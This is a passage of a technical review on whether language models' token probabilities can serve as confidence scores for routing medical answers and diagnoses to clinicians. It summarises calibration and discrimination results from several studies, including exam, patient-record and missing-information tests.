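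In three of the four tasks, the recovered probabilities still ranked answers usefully, even where they overstated accuracy. The exception was counting, where the candidate with the highest recovered probability was wrong in all 126 cases, although the counts the model wrote out were closer to the truth, on average, than those of the second version. Tang and Chen attribute the counting failure to the recovery method, because a candidate from the list may not be text the model would have written.

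### Token probabilities after long reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its final answer, and the probability of each answer token depends on that text. If the reasoning ends with "the findings fit acute cholecystitis best", the model only has to repeat the name, and each of the four diagnosis tokens might have a probability of 0.99. If the reasoning favours cholecystitis in 60% of runs and pancreatitis in 40%, each diagnosis token could still have a probability of 0.99 in every run. The diagnosis token probabilities don't reflect most of the uncertainty, which comes from the variation in reasoning between runs.

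Averaging token probabilities over the reasoning as well is also a problem, because most of those tokens are ordinary connecting text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested this on competition and school mathematics with eight open-weight models. The geometric mean over the whole text had an average calibration error of 39.3%. They cite three 2025 papers that had already warned of overconfidence in such scores.

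One remedy is UQAC, which Li and colleagues published in 2025. It traces the model's attention weights back from the answer to find the reasoning tokens that most influenced it, then multiplies those tokens' probabilities. This reduced the average error to 30.8%. But when they replaced the probabilities with a single constant, calibration generally improved further. The score then depended only on how many tokens UQAC had selected, so the individual probabilities may have contributed little.

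Li and colleagues therefore ran a second model over the same reasoning and counted the tokens at which the two models' probabilities differed sharply. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. The average error was 13.0%. These results concern calibration in mathematics and do not establish how well any of the scores would rank clinical answers, which matters more for routing.

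The counting method can also work without the original model's probabilities, by comparing two other models on its reasoning. This still requires the reasoning text, which Anthropic does not return through its OpenAI-compatible interface. With an open-weight model, a site can score the diagnosis and the reasoning separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Settings to record and hold constant

A threshold applies only to the setup it was chosen on. The site needs to record the exact model version, since a new version can give different probabilities to the same words, and the quantization, which is the rounding of the model's parameters to save memory. Rounding shifts the logits slightly. In a choice between two tokens, if the leading token's logit advantage drops from 2.2 to 2.0, its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, which is enough to move a short answer across a threshold.

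The site should also record the full prompt, including any output template, the temperature, top-k and top-p settings, the reasoning effort, and whether the software reads probabilities before or after temperature and truncation. It should record the serving program because two common ones return different values (*Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*). It should define the scored span with an exact rule, such as "the tokens of the diagnosis field, without the field name or punctuation".

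A hospital running its own model can check for accidental changes by saving a set of past prompts and outputs and rescoring that text after every update. If the scores change, the hospital can't rely on the old threshold until it has tested it again on cases with known answers. Unchanged scores are only partly reassuring, because an update to the prompt or temperature can still change what the model writes for new patients.

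## How well the score tracks correctness in exam questions and short answers

Multiple-choice exams are the simplest test of whether token probability tracks correctness. The answer is a single letter, usually one token, so its geometric mean is that token's probability. Grading is also easy, because nobody has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing.

### Answer letters on a medical licensing exam

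In May and June 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine language models 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each model had to reply in a fixed sentence that gave one answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested how well the letter's token probability and the stated confidence each predicted whether the answer was right.

Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 89% for GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence was typically above 80, in multiples of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong. GPT-3.5's median stated confidence was 100, although it got about 40% of the questions wrong.

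| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Best threshold for token probability | Retained accuracy at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 85% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% |
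| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% |

Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models. Both scores worked better in more accurate models. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge also has more meaningful probabilities. If so, the score is least helpful for the models that make the most errors.

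The difference in calibration was much smaller. GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. Giving every answer a score of 0.89, the model's overall accuracy, would also produce a Brier score of about 0.10. Stated confidence was therefore about as good as a constant score by this measure, even though it had some ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

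### What the best threshold does to 1,000 questions

The thresholds in the table maximize Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For GPT-4o with token probability, these shares were 79% and 13%. The counts in the first row below come from these shares and the model's accuracy of 89%. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Per 1,000 questions | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Deferred, correct | Deferred, wrong |
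|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probability | 703 | 14 | 187 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 587 | 29 | 303 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5, token probability | 397 | 148 | 204 | 251 |

With token probability, the system accepts about 717 of GPT-4o's answers, including 14 errors, and defers about 283, including 96 errors. A clinician who reviewed 283 answers chosen at random would see only about 31 errors. If the system used stated confidence instead, the clinician would review about 100 more answers, yet twice as many errors would go unchecked. For GPT-3.5, even with token probability, 148 of the 544 accepted answers are wrong, far too many for clinical use.

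Youden's J gives equal weight to accepting 1% of the wrong answers and deferring 1% of the correct ones. For GPT-4o, those are 1.1 and 8.9 answers per 1,000 questions, so one unchecked error counts as much as about eight unnecessary reviews. A hospital that considered a missed error much worse than that would need a higher threshold, which it could choose by another method. Bentegeac and colleagues also do not report testing the thresholds on a separate set of questions, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse.

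For GPT-4o, the best threshold rounds to 100%. The true value is between 99.5% and 100%, so the system would defer an answer with a token probability of 99%. A hospital could not use the rounded figure, because a threshold of exactly 100% would defer every answer with a lower probability.

The useful differences are in the later decimal places. Probabilities of 0.996 and 0.9999 both round to 100%, but if only two answer letters are in contention, the leading letter's logit is 5.5 higher than the other's in the first case and 9.2 higher in the second. Routing software should therefore store unrounded log-probabilities, and whoever sets the threshold should use them.

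### Scoring the whole reply, and exams in other languages

Bentegeac and colleagues also tested a score they call perplexity, which is the product of the reciprocals of all the token probabilities in the reply. Unlike the perplexity defined earlier, it does not correct for length. It performed worse than the answer letter's probability in every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.77, versus 0.84 for the letter's probability.

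This result probably also applies to the geometric mean of the whole reply. Because the replies followed one template, they had nearly the same length, and taking the kth root would hardly change their order. The reply also contained the stated confidence, so a split in probability between "90" and "95" could lower the score even if the medical answer had a high probability. By contrast, the entropy of the possible answer letters did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter.

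The researchers repeated the test on exams from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. Token probability still did better than stated confidence, but it was weak for small models on the 3,413 questions from mainland China. Its AUROC there was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 on the US exam. The researchers think the models had seen too little Chinese text in training. A hospital that works in a language other than English would need to test token probability in that language.

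### Newer models and answers of a few words

Newer models have replaced all nine of these. OpenAI's current models return log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, if at all, so repeating the test on them would poorly reflect how hospitals are likely to use them. The newer tests therefore mostly use open-weight models.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested the geometric mean itself on written answers of a few words. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, and four sets of general-knowledge, science and school questions. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence. Kim and Kang kept both fixed and computed the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities with different text before the answer.

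| Score | Text before the answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The original prompt | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | The original prompt | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | The question alone | 0.57 |

The advantage over stated confidence was much smaller than on the medical exam, and it depended on scoring the answer under the prompt that had produced it. When the prompt contained only the question, the geometric mean ranked answers only slightly better than chance. Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short answer. This is probably because, without that instruction, a model might begin with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even when the model would rarely give a different answer.

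The average score rose from 0.15 with the question alone to 0.73 with the original prompt, so a threshold chosen under one prompt would not work under the other. This matters to a hospital that gets the probabilities in a separate checking step, where software feeds a finished answer back to a model. Kim and Kang found that answers the same model had written for a different prompt averaged 0.55 when scored under the original prompt, compared with 0.73 for the original answers.

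Under the original prompt, the average score was 0.83 for correct answers and 0.66 for wrong ones. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the average score was higher than the accuracy, so the geometric mean was overconfident even where it ranked answers fairly well. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean barely changed the comparison with stated confidence, as one might expect with such short answers.

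Stated confidence is especially misleading on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Token probabilities had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in every model, although the error still ranged from 0.09 to 0.50. On easier questions, neither score was consistently better calibrated.

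### When the model explains its answer

The probability of the answer letter is easy to find only if the model writes the letter straight away. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the same five models to reason before answering school science questions, but their software still took the first character as the answer. Measured accuracy dropped from 80% to 14% because replies began with words such as "The" or "Let". When they added "Final answer:" after the reasoning and made the model write one letter, accuracy returned to 81%. Software that reads the probability of the first token would likewise read the wrong token, with no obvious sign of an error.

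Even when the software finds the answer letter, that letter can have a high probability after incorrect reasoning. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that improbable tokens within the reasoning may signal an error. Scoring the whole explanation might therefore help.

Results on medical questions are discouraging. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) gave ten open-weight models 1,810 questions from eleven specialties and asked for a long answer with the chosen letter in brackets. Some of the questions came from the same US exam collection that Bentegeac and colleagues used. The confidence scores covered the entire answer. Most scores that needed no repeated sampling, including the average token probability, were poor at both discrimination and calibration. Using the minimum or maximum token probability instead of the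 average made almost no difference.

The best score came from measuring consistency across repeated runs. Testoni and Calixto generated ten answers to each question and measured how widely the chosen letters varied. This worked well for nearly all the models, including the smallest, but took ten times as much computation as a single answer. Free-text diagnoses involve the same tradeoff between computation and reliability, with the added difficulty of deciding which answers agree.

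### Comparing different patients and comparing repeated answers

Zenn and Geiping, mentioned earlier, found somewhat more encouraging results for explained answers. Probability helped to compare answers to different questions, but not repeated answers to the same question. They tested models from three open-weight families on up to 500 questions from each set. On MedQA, the models reasoned step by step before choosing a letter.

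The relationship across questions was most consistent for instruction-tuned models. It was stronger where the model was more accurate, which fits the pattern on the licensing exam. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens, as the geometric mean does, barely changed the rank correlations.

The main correlations can make the score look more useful than it is. Zenn and Geiping sorted the replies into ten groups by probability and correlated each group's average probability with its accuracy. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual replies, which a router has to decide on one at a time. The correlation can therefore be strong even when many high-scoring replies are wrong.

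The researchers also generated 32 replies to each question and checked whether the more probable ones were more often right. For most question sets, the correlations were spread evenly around zero, so a more probable reply was about as likely to be worse as better. Only the mathematics set had a positive average correlation. A simple majority vote among the answers generally worked better than giving more weight to the probable ones.

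Both findings can be true because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers five times for each of two patients. The first has a typical case of appendicitis, and all five answers are correct, with scores from 0.94 to 0.97. The second has an unusual presentation, and three of the five answers are wrong, with all five scores between 0.78 and 0.84. The highest-scoring answer for the second patient could easily be wrong, because the differences between the five scores may come from wording. But routing only requires separating the two cases, and a threshold of 0.90 still sends the second patient to a clinician and accepts the answer for the first.

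### Questions about real patient records

Hospital records may cover many years and contain irrelevant or conflicting entries, unlike the short, tidy case descriptions in exam questions. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on the records of 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer. The 1,664 questions asked for facts such as which breast was affected or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The models received the full record, mostly in Finnish, and a list of possible answers.

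For each option, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens and applied softmax to the averages. Since the exponential of an average log-probability is the geometric mean, this is the same as dividing each option's geometric mean gᵢ by the sum for all options:

Pᵢ = gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ

The model's answer was the option with the highest value, and that value was its confidence. The test covered eleven models, five of which appear below. We calculated the average confidence of each of the five from its reported accuracy and bias.

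| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 98.8% | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 96.4% | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.123 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 74.4% | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 83.9% | 0.238 |

The first four models have similar accuracy, but their average confidence ranges from 74% to 99%, so a threshold chosen for one would not suit another. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medical use, was less well calibrated than the general model of the same size.

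The formula may explain some of the underconfidence. Suppose the options are "invasive ductal carcinoma" and "invasive lobular carcinoma", each with three tokens. The model gives "ductal" a probability of 0.90, "lobular" 0.08, and every other token 0.99. The geometric means are 0.96 and 0.43, which gives the ductal option a confidence of only 0.69. Plain products would give it 0.92. Averaging in the two easy tokens that the options share makes the wrong one look more plausible.

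Saukkoriipi and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so their results do not show whether low confidence would have identified the errors. They also excluded from this test reasoning models and 242 questions that the oncologist answered differently on a second reading. Those questions were probably among the hardest, where a review system would be most useful.

The oncologist judged that 48 of Llama 3.1 70B's 1,664 free-text answers contained clinically significant errors. In 16 cases, the model made such an error with one wording of a question but answered an equivalent wording correctly.

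### Confidence in an answer and a patient's risk of disease

The answers to the Finnish questions were already in the records. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a different task, predicting whether a patient has a disease, and token probabilities failed at it completely. They used data from 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), 16% had an irregular heart rhythm and 11% had heart failure. Physicians had established the diagnoses from the patients' charts.

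The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B whether the patient had each disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and used the probability of "A" as the patient's risk. In this study, the AUROC is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher risk than one without it, so it measures something different from the AUROC on the licensing exam.

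The average AUROC was 0.499, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.478 to 0.519. Asking the models to state the risk as a percentage gave 0.509. All the token-based risks fell between 0.323 and 0.337, regardless of the patient or disease. The calibration error was only 0.07 for sepsis, mainly because a risk of about 0.33 happens to be fairly close to the 43% of patients who had it. For the two rarer diseases, the error was between 0.18 and 0.25.

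The models' internal numerical representations of the text contained some useful information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on these representations, its AUROC for sepsis was nearly as high as that of a classifier trained directly on the original measurements. So the failure was at least partly in turning that information into a probability of "A" or "B". Both language models are now well out of date, and a current one might do better, but the more general problem would remain.

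Exam writers include the details needed to find the answer they consider correct. A perfectly informed model could give that answer a probability close to 1 on every question, so a lower probability suggests that the model lacks knowledge or has misread the case. With a real patient, some uncertainty remains even for a perfect expert. If 20 out of 100 patients with the same symptoms and test results have pneumonia, the right risk estimate for each is 20% until someone does another test.

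The main phase of training doesn't teach a model to produce that 20%, because the texts it learns to predict are not a record of how often patients with particular results turn out to have pneumonia. Case reports, for example, tend to describe unusual patients, and textbooks often describe typical ones.

The difference also affects what a clinician should see. Suppose a system gives "pneumonia" a score of 0.95. If diagnoses with similar scores were usually right in previous cases, the system can use the score for routing. But displaying it as a 95% chance of pneumonia could persuade the clinician to skip a chest X-ray. Only testing the scores against the diagnoses of similar patients could justify showing that percentage.

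## How well the score tracks correctness in free-text diagnoses

When a model writes its own diagnosis, token probabilities separate right from wrong answers fairly well on some sets of cases and hardly at all on others. The model has to produce the diagnosis rather than recognize it in a list of options, as it would in a multiple-choice question. The disease name may take several tokens, several wordings may be correct, and the facts needed to settle the diagnosis may be missing.

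### A benchmark of 27 confidence methods

In January 2026, Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence in free-text diagnoses. Ten used the token probabilities of a single answer, 13 used agreement between repeated runs, and four had the model judge its own answer.

The cases came from three datasets. DDXPlus contributed 171 synthetic patients, whose symptoms GPT-4.1 rewrote as conversations with a doctor. MediTOD contributed 231 doctor-patient dialogues, and MedQA contributed 181 exam cases without their answer options. The researchers showed the models 1% (a single exchange or sentence), 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each case and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of the case shown.

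A good confidence score should rise with accuracy. The table shows the correlation between the two across the six levels for Llama 3.1. A correlation of 1 means that they rise together in a straight line.

| Score | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Highest token probability | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
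| Mean entropy | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Relevance-weighted tokens (TokenSAR) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Perplexity, the reciprocal of the generation-confidence score, followed accuracy closely on the exam cases and much less closely on the two sets of dialogues.

Discrimination varied in the same way. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA and 0.50 on DDXPlus. The best token-based method on each dataset reached 0.77 on MedQA, 0.59 on DDXPlus and 0.56 on MediTOD. Stated confidence did worse than the best token-based method on MedQA but better on the two dialogue datasets, with 0.67 on DDXPlus and 0.64 on MediTOD.

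Each correlation is based on only six points, so it is less informative than it looks. Even if the six levels were independent, the 95% confidence interval for perplexity's correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.93 on DDXPlus and from about 0.81 to nearly 1 on MedQA, so the two intervals overlap.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that a score can pick out wrong diagnoses. The highest token probability in an answer comes from the token that was easiest to predict, so it doesn't reflect doubt about the disease. It had a higher correlation than perplexity on both sets of dialogues, but Ren and colleagues found that it was poor at separating correct from incorrect diagnoses on DDXPlus. AUROC is therefore more useful than correlation for deciding which outputs to send to clinicians.

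All the token-level results come from Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 only with the 11 methods that don't need access to the model's probabilities. They also used the benchmark to present their own method, MedConf, which had the highest AUROC in every comparison. Their explanations of why token probabilities fail are therefore also arguments for MedConf, though each can be checked separately.

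### Earlier results on diagnosis and treatment

An earlier comparison tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on open-ended questions about diagnosis or treatment. The questions came from medical exams, published case reports and scenarios modelled on hospital patients, and physicians graded the answers. Ren and colleagues criticize the comparison for testing only a few dated methods.

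Agreement across 15 runs was usually the best guide to correctness. Its AUROC reached 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment with GPT-4, and 0.68 and 0.75 with Llama 3. The AUROCs for average and minimum token probability were often below 0.70. However, stated confidence was the best guide for diagnosis with Llama 3, and token probability was the best for treatment with Llama 2.

Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers less well in GPT-4 and Llama 3 than in the two older models, although the newer models were more accurate. On the licensing exam, however, the more accurate models had more useful token probabilities. One possible reason for the difference is that nearly all the prompts in the earlier comparison asked the model to reason before answering, which can leave little uncertainty in the answer tokens.

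Most scores also worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. A treatment question often has several partly correct answers but only one best answer, so a model can give a reasonable answer that the grader marks wrong.

### Long names with one uncertain token

Ren and colleagues illustrate one weakness of the score with a patient whom a model wrongly diagnosed with "anticholinergic toxicity", poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The name took five tokens: Ant, ich, olin, ergic and toxicity. The model was very uncertain about "Ant", but once it had written that token, the other four had very high probabilities, so the wrong diagnosis received a score of 0.754.

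That score is an arithmetic mean, and a geometric mean would have been lower. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.10 and each of the other four has 0.95. The arithmetic mean is

(0.10 + 4 × 0.95) / 5 = 0.78

and the geometric mean is

(0.10 × 0.95⁴)^(1/5) = 0.61

The geometric mean still depends heavily on the length of the name. In the table, the first token always has a probability of 0.10 and each later token has a probability of 0.95. Only the number of later tokens changes.

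| Tokens in the name | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.063 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.70, a system using the geometric mean would send the five-token name to a clinician and accept the ten-token one, even though the uncertainty about the first token was the same for both. It would also send a correct one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.69 to a clinician.

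Averaging can hide one token's low probability in a long diagnosis name, as it does with an uncertain dose in a long medication instruction. Using the minimum or the product instead can fix this. The minimum stays at 0.10 however long the name is, and the product falls only slightly as the name gets longer. A site could also score only the token where the possible diagnoses diverge, if its software could find that token.

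The minimum token probability can be low even when the model strongly favors a diagnosis, if the model could equally have worded it another way, such as "Toxicity from anticholinergic drugs".

One of the token-based methods in the benchmark, claim conditioned probability, tries to separate meaning from wording. It replaces a token with the model's own alternatives and uses another model to judge whether the meaning changes. It then divides the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the combined probability of those that keep it and those that contradict it. Suppose a model writes "severe" with a probability of 0.40, and its alternatives are "serious" at 0.40 and "mild" at 0.20. The score for that token is

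(0.40 + 0.40) / (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 0.80

instead of 0.40. On DDXPlus, this method's correlation with accuracy was 0.85, the highest of the ten token-based methods. But replacing "Ant" with the beginning of another disease name would leave a nonsense word, so the method may help least with the long names that cause the problem.

Other evidence suggests that changing only how token probabilities are averaged helps little. TokenSAR weights tokens by relevance, but its correlations were close to those of perplexity on all three datasets.

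*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. One test measured how well each score predicted which correct answers would become wrong when a "none of the above" option was added. For MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.66 and the lowest token probability had 0.65. Scoring only the answer's label raised the AUROC to 0.81. For Qwen2-VL-7B, all three scores had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78. At least for MedGemma, the choice of tokens mattered much more than how their probabilities were combined.

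### Common diseases and rare ones

A model can also give a high probability to every token of a wrong diagnosis, in which case no average of those probabilities will reveal the error. Ren and colleagues argue that for a patient who reports only a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia should be about equally probable, but that a model repeatedly writes "flu" because it has learned to favor common conditions.

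Equal probabilities are a questionable standard because flu is more common than pneumonia, so a doctor who knows only that the patient has a fever should consider flu more likely. The model's preference for flu becomes a problem if it doesn't match how common flu is among the hospital's patients, or doesn't weaken enough when the evidence points to another disease.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, but the model writes "influenza" in two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. The arithmetic and geometric means are both 0.97, the minimum is 0.95 and the product is 0.94. A system with a threshold of 0.90 would accept the wrong diagnosis whichever of these scores it used.

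Ren and colleagues use the flu example to criticize run-to-run consistency, but it applies equally to token probabilities. If a model gives "influenza" a probability of 0.94, about 94 in 100 runs will produce it, so a high token probability also means high agreement between runs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used cases designed to defeat familiar patterns. Confidence based on repeated runs was too high even for the best-performing models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

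A possible correction is to compare the probability of a diagnosis with and without the patient's information. This is the idea behind pointwise mutual information, another of the token-based methods in the benchmark. For a diagnosis of k tokens, the score is

(1/k) Σ ln [p(token i, given the patient) / p(token i, without the patient)]

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the diagnosis. We have written the ratio so that a higher value means more confidence. A disease that the model tends to name for any patient gets little credit.

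The correction can be too strong. Suppose each disease name is one token, and the patient's symptoms raise the probability of flu from 0.30 to 0.60 and that of a rare infection from 0.001 to 0.02. The ratio is 2 for flu and 20 for the infection, so the infection scores higher even though its probability is 30 times lower. On DDXPlus, this method had the highest AUROC of the token-based methods, but only 0.59.

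For very rare diseases, the main problem is often that the model is almost never right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, sampled 2,000 cases from a collection of 10,374 patient records. Eight small open-weight models were given a list of each patient's signs and symptoms and ranked up to five possible diseases. They put the correct disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least 1 in 100,000 people. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer people than that, no model put the correct disease first in more than 4.6% of cases.

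Part of this gap comes from diseases with many patients in the collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, accuracy on the less rare diseases was about two to six times as high as on the ultra-rare ones.

They used stated confidence, but low accuracy limits every confidence score in the same way. If a model is right in a share p of cases and the system accepts a share c, then

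retained accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

A model with 4.6% accuracy diagnoses 46 of 1,000 patients correctly. If a system accepts 100 of the 1,000 diagnoses, at most 46 of them can be correct, even if its score ranks every correct diagnosis above every wrong one. Recalibrating the score or changing how it is averaged cannot raise this limit, because neither changes the diagnoses.

More accurate models raise the limit on retained accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases when it reasoned before answering. If its confidence score ranked every correct diagnosis above every wrong one, all the accepted diagnoses would be correct at 10% coverage, but at most 45% could be correct at 50% coverage. A hospital that checks only its overall accuracy could miss poor performance on rare diseases, because few of its patients have them.

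### Missing facts

A diagnosis can be premature even when it fits all the information the model has about a patient. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a patient reports stomach pain and fever, and the model diagnoses food poisoning. That fits the conversation, but so would appendicitis or a urinary tract infection. Ren and colleagues conclude that a confidence score should measure both whether the diagnosis is correct and whether there is enough information to make it.

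Across many patients, these two requirements are largely the same. If 40% of patients with the same pain and fever have food poisoning, a calibrated score for that diagnosis would be 0.40, even without a separate measure of completeness. But token probabilities often stay high when facts are missing.

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) measured how well confidence tracks correctness by showing models different parts of the same case. They had each model write ten diagnoses from the same information and counted how many were correct. Separately, they asked the model whether the information was enough for a correct answer, with "A" meaning answer now and "S" meaning seek more information. They took the probability of "A" relative to "S" as the model's confidence.

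This differs from the generation-confidence score because the model gives it before writing any diagnosis, but it still tests whether a token probability changes when facts are missing. In one case, a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, was vomiting bile and had not passed stool since birth. An X-ray suggested a blockage, but only a biopsy could confirm the cause. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model.

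| Information shown | Correct diagnoses out of ten | Probability of "answer now" | Same probability after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained model gave a probability close to 1 that it could answer from the history alone, although eight of its ten diagnoses were wrong. Adding the decisive biopsy result to the history and X-ray raised the probability only from 0.99 to 1.00. A system with a threshold of 0.90 would have answered at every stage.

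On general-knowledge questions that required three linked facts, the same model's confidence rose with each relevant paragraph it received, whether or not the question had become answerable. On one type of question, its confidence reached 0.71 after two of the three paragraphs, when only 6% of its answers were correct.

The last column of the table shows the effect of SuffiCE, a method in which Li and colleagues trained the model to match its confidence to its success rate on partial and complete versions of training cases. On free-text MedQA questions, SuffiCE raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.71 to 0.80 for Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model. Rescaling the original probabilities lowered the Brier score for Qwen3.5-9B from 0.27 to 0.13 but left its AUROC at 0.75.

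The training needs cases with known diagnoses, and the MedQA test used only 63 of them, shown in 302 versions. The trained model was still overconfident on the Hirschsprung history, where it estimated a confidence of 0.50 but only two of ten answers were correct. However, one model can estimate confidence in another model's answers. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted them at least as accurately as Kimi did, measured by the Brier score. A hospital might therefore use this method with a commercial model that returns no log-probabilities.

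Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took a less direct approach to missing information in *When Confidence Fails*. They replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option only 38% of the time, yet the average probability of its chosen letter was 0.88. The average was 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.28 for Llama 3 8B, close to the 0.25 that four equally probable options would give.

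That test removed the correct answer but left the patient's information complete, so a model that could identify the missing answer had reason to reject the "insufficient information" option. The 0.88 average also includes the questions on which GPT-4o did choose that option. The result shows that a model can give a high probability to the letter of a wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence than the Hirschsprung case about how models respond to missing symptoms or test results.

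*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) examined unclear medical questions. Mean token entropy had AUROCs of about 0.32 to 0.60, depending on the model and the question set. A value below 0.50 means the score tended to rank the questions in the wrong order. A detector trained for the task was nearly perfect, so the questions could be told apart.

The clinician may get no warning from an answer's wording either. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that withheld the second half of a user's final message. One model interpreted a cholesterol test and made a recommendation even though it never received the question. Some of the other answers were borderline, because conditional advice with a warning about when to seek care can be reasonable.

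If all of an answer's token probabilities stay high when facts are missing, no way of averaging them will reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem when they withheld the medical history from their diagnostic agent. The system needs either a model whose probabilities fall when facts are missing or a separate check on the evidence.

### Comparing the diagnosis with the evidence

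Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, is a separate check of this kind. After the model writes a diagnosis, software retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical articles, textbooks and Wikipedia. The model uses them to list the expected symptoms and rate each one's importance. It then marks each symptom as supported by, contradicted by, or missing from the patient's information, and uses these labels to write a confidence score from 0 to 100.

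In the researchers' example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever is diagnosed with appendicitis. The fever supports the diagnosis, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30. A clinician can also use the list of missing symptoms to decide what to ask or test next, which a low token probability doesn't show.

MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across the three datasets and two models, on average 0.056 higher than the best alternative in each comparison. This lead is uncertain because the paper reports two different AUROCs for MedConf with Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus, 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.772 in a later test of its components. The difference is nearly as large as the average lead.

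Ren and colleagues also used each score to decide when to end a simulated consultation. The agent kept asking questions until the score passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis.

| Score that ended the consultation | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
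| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

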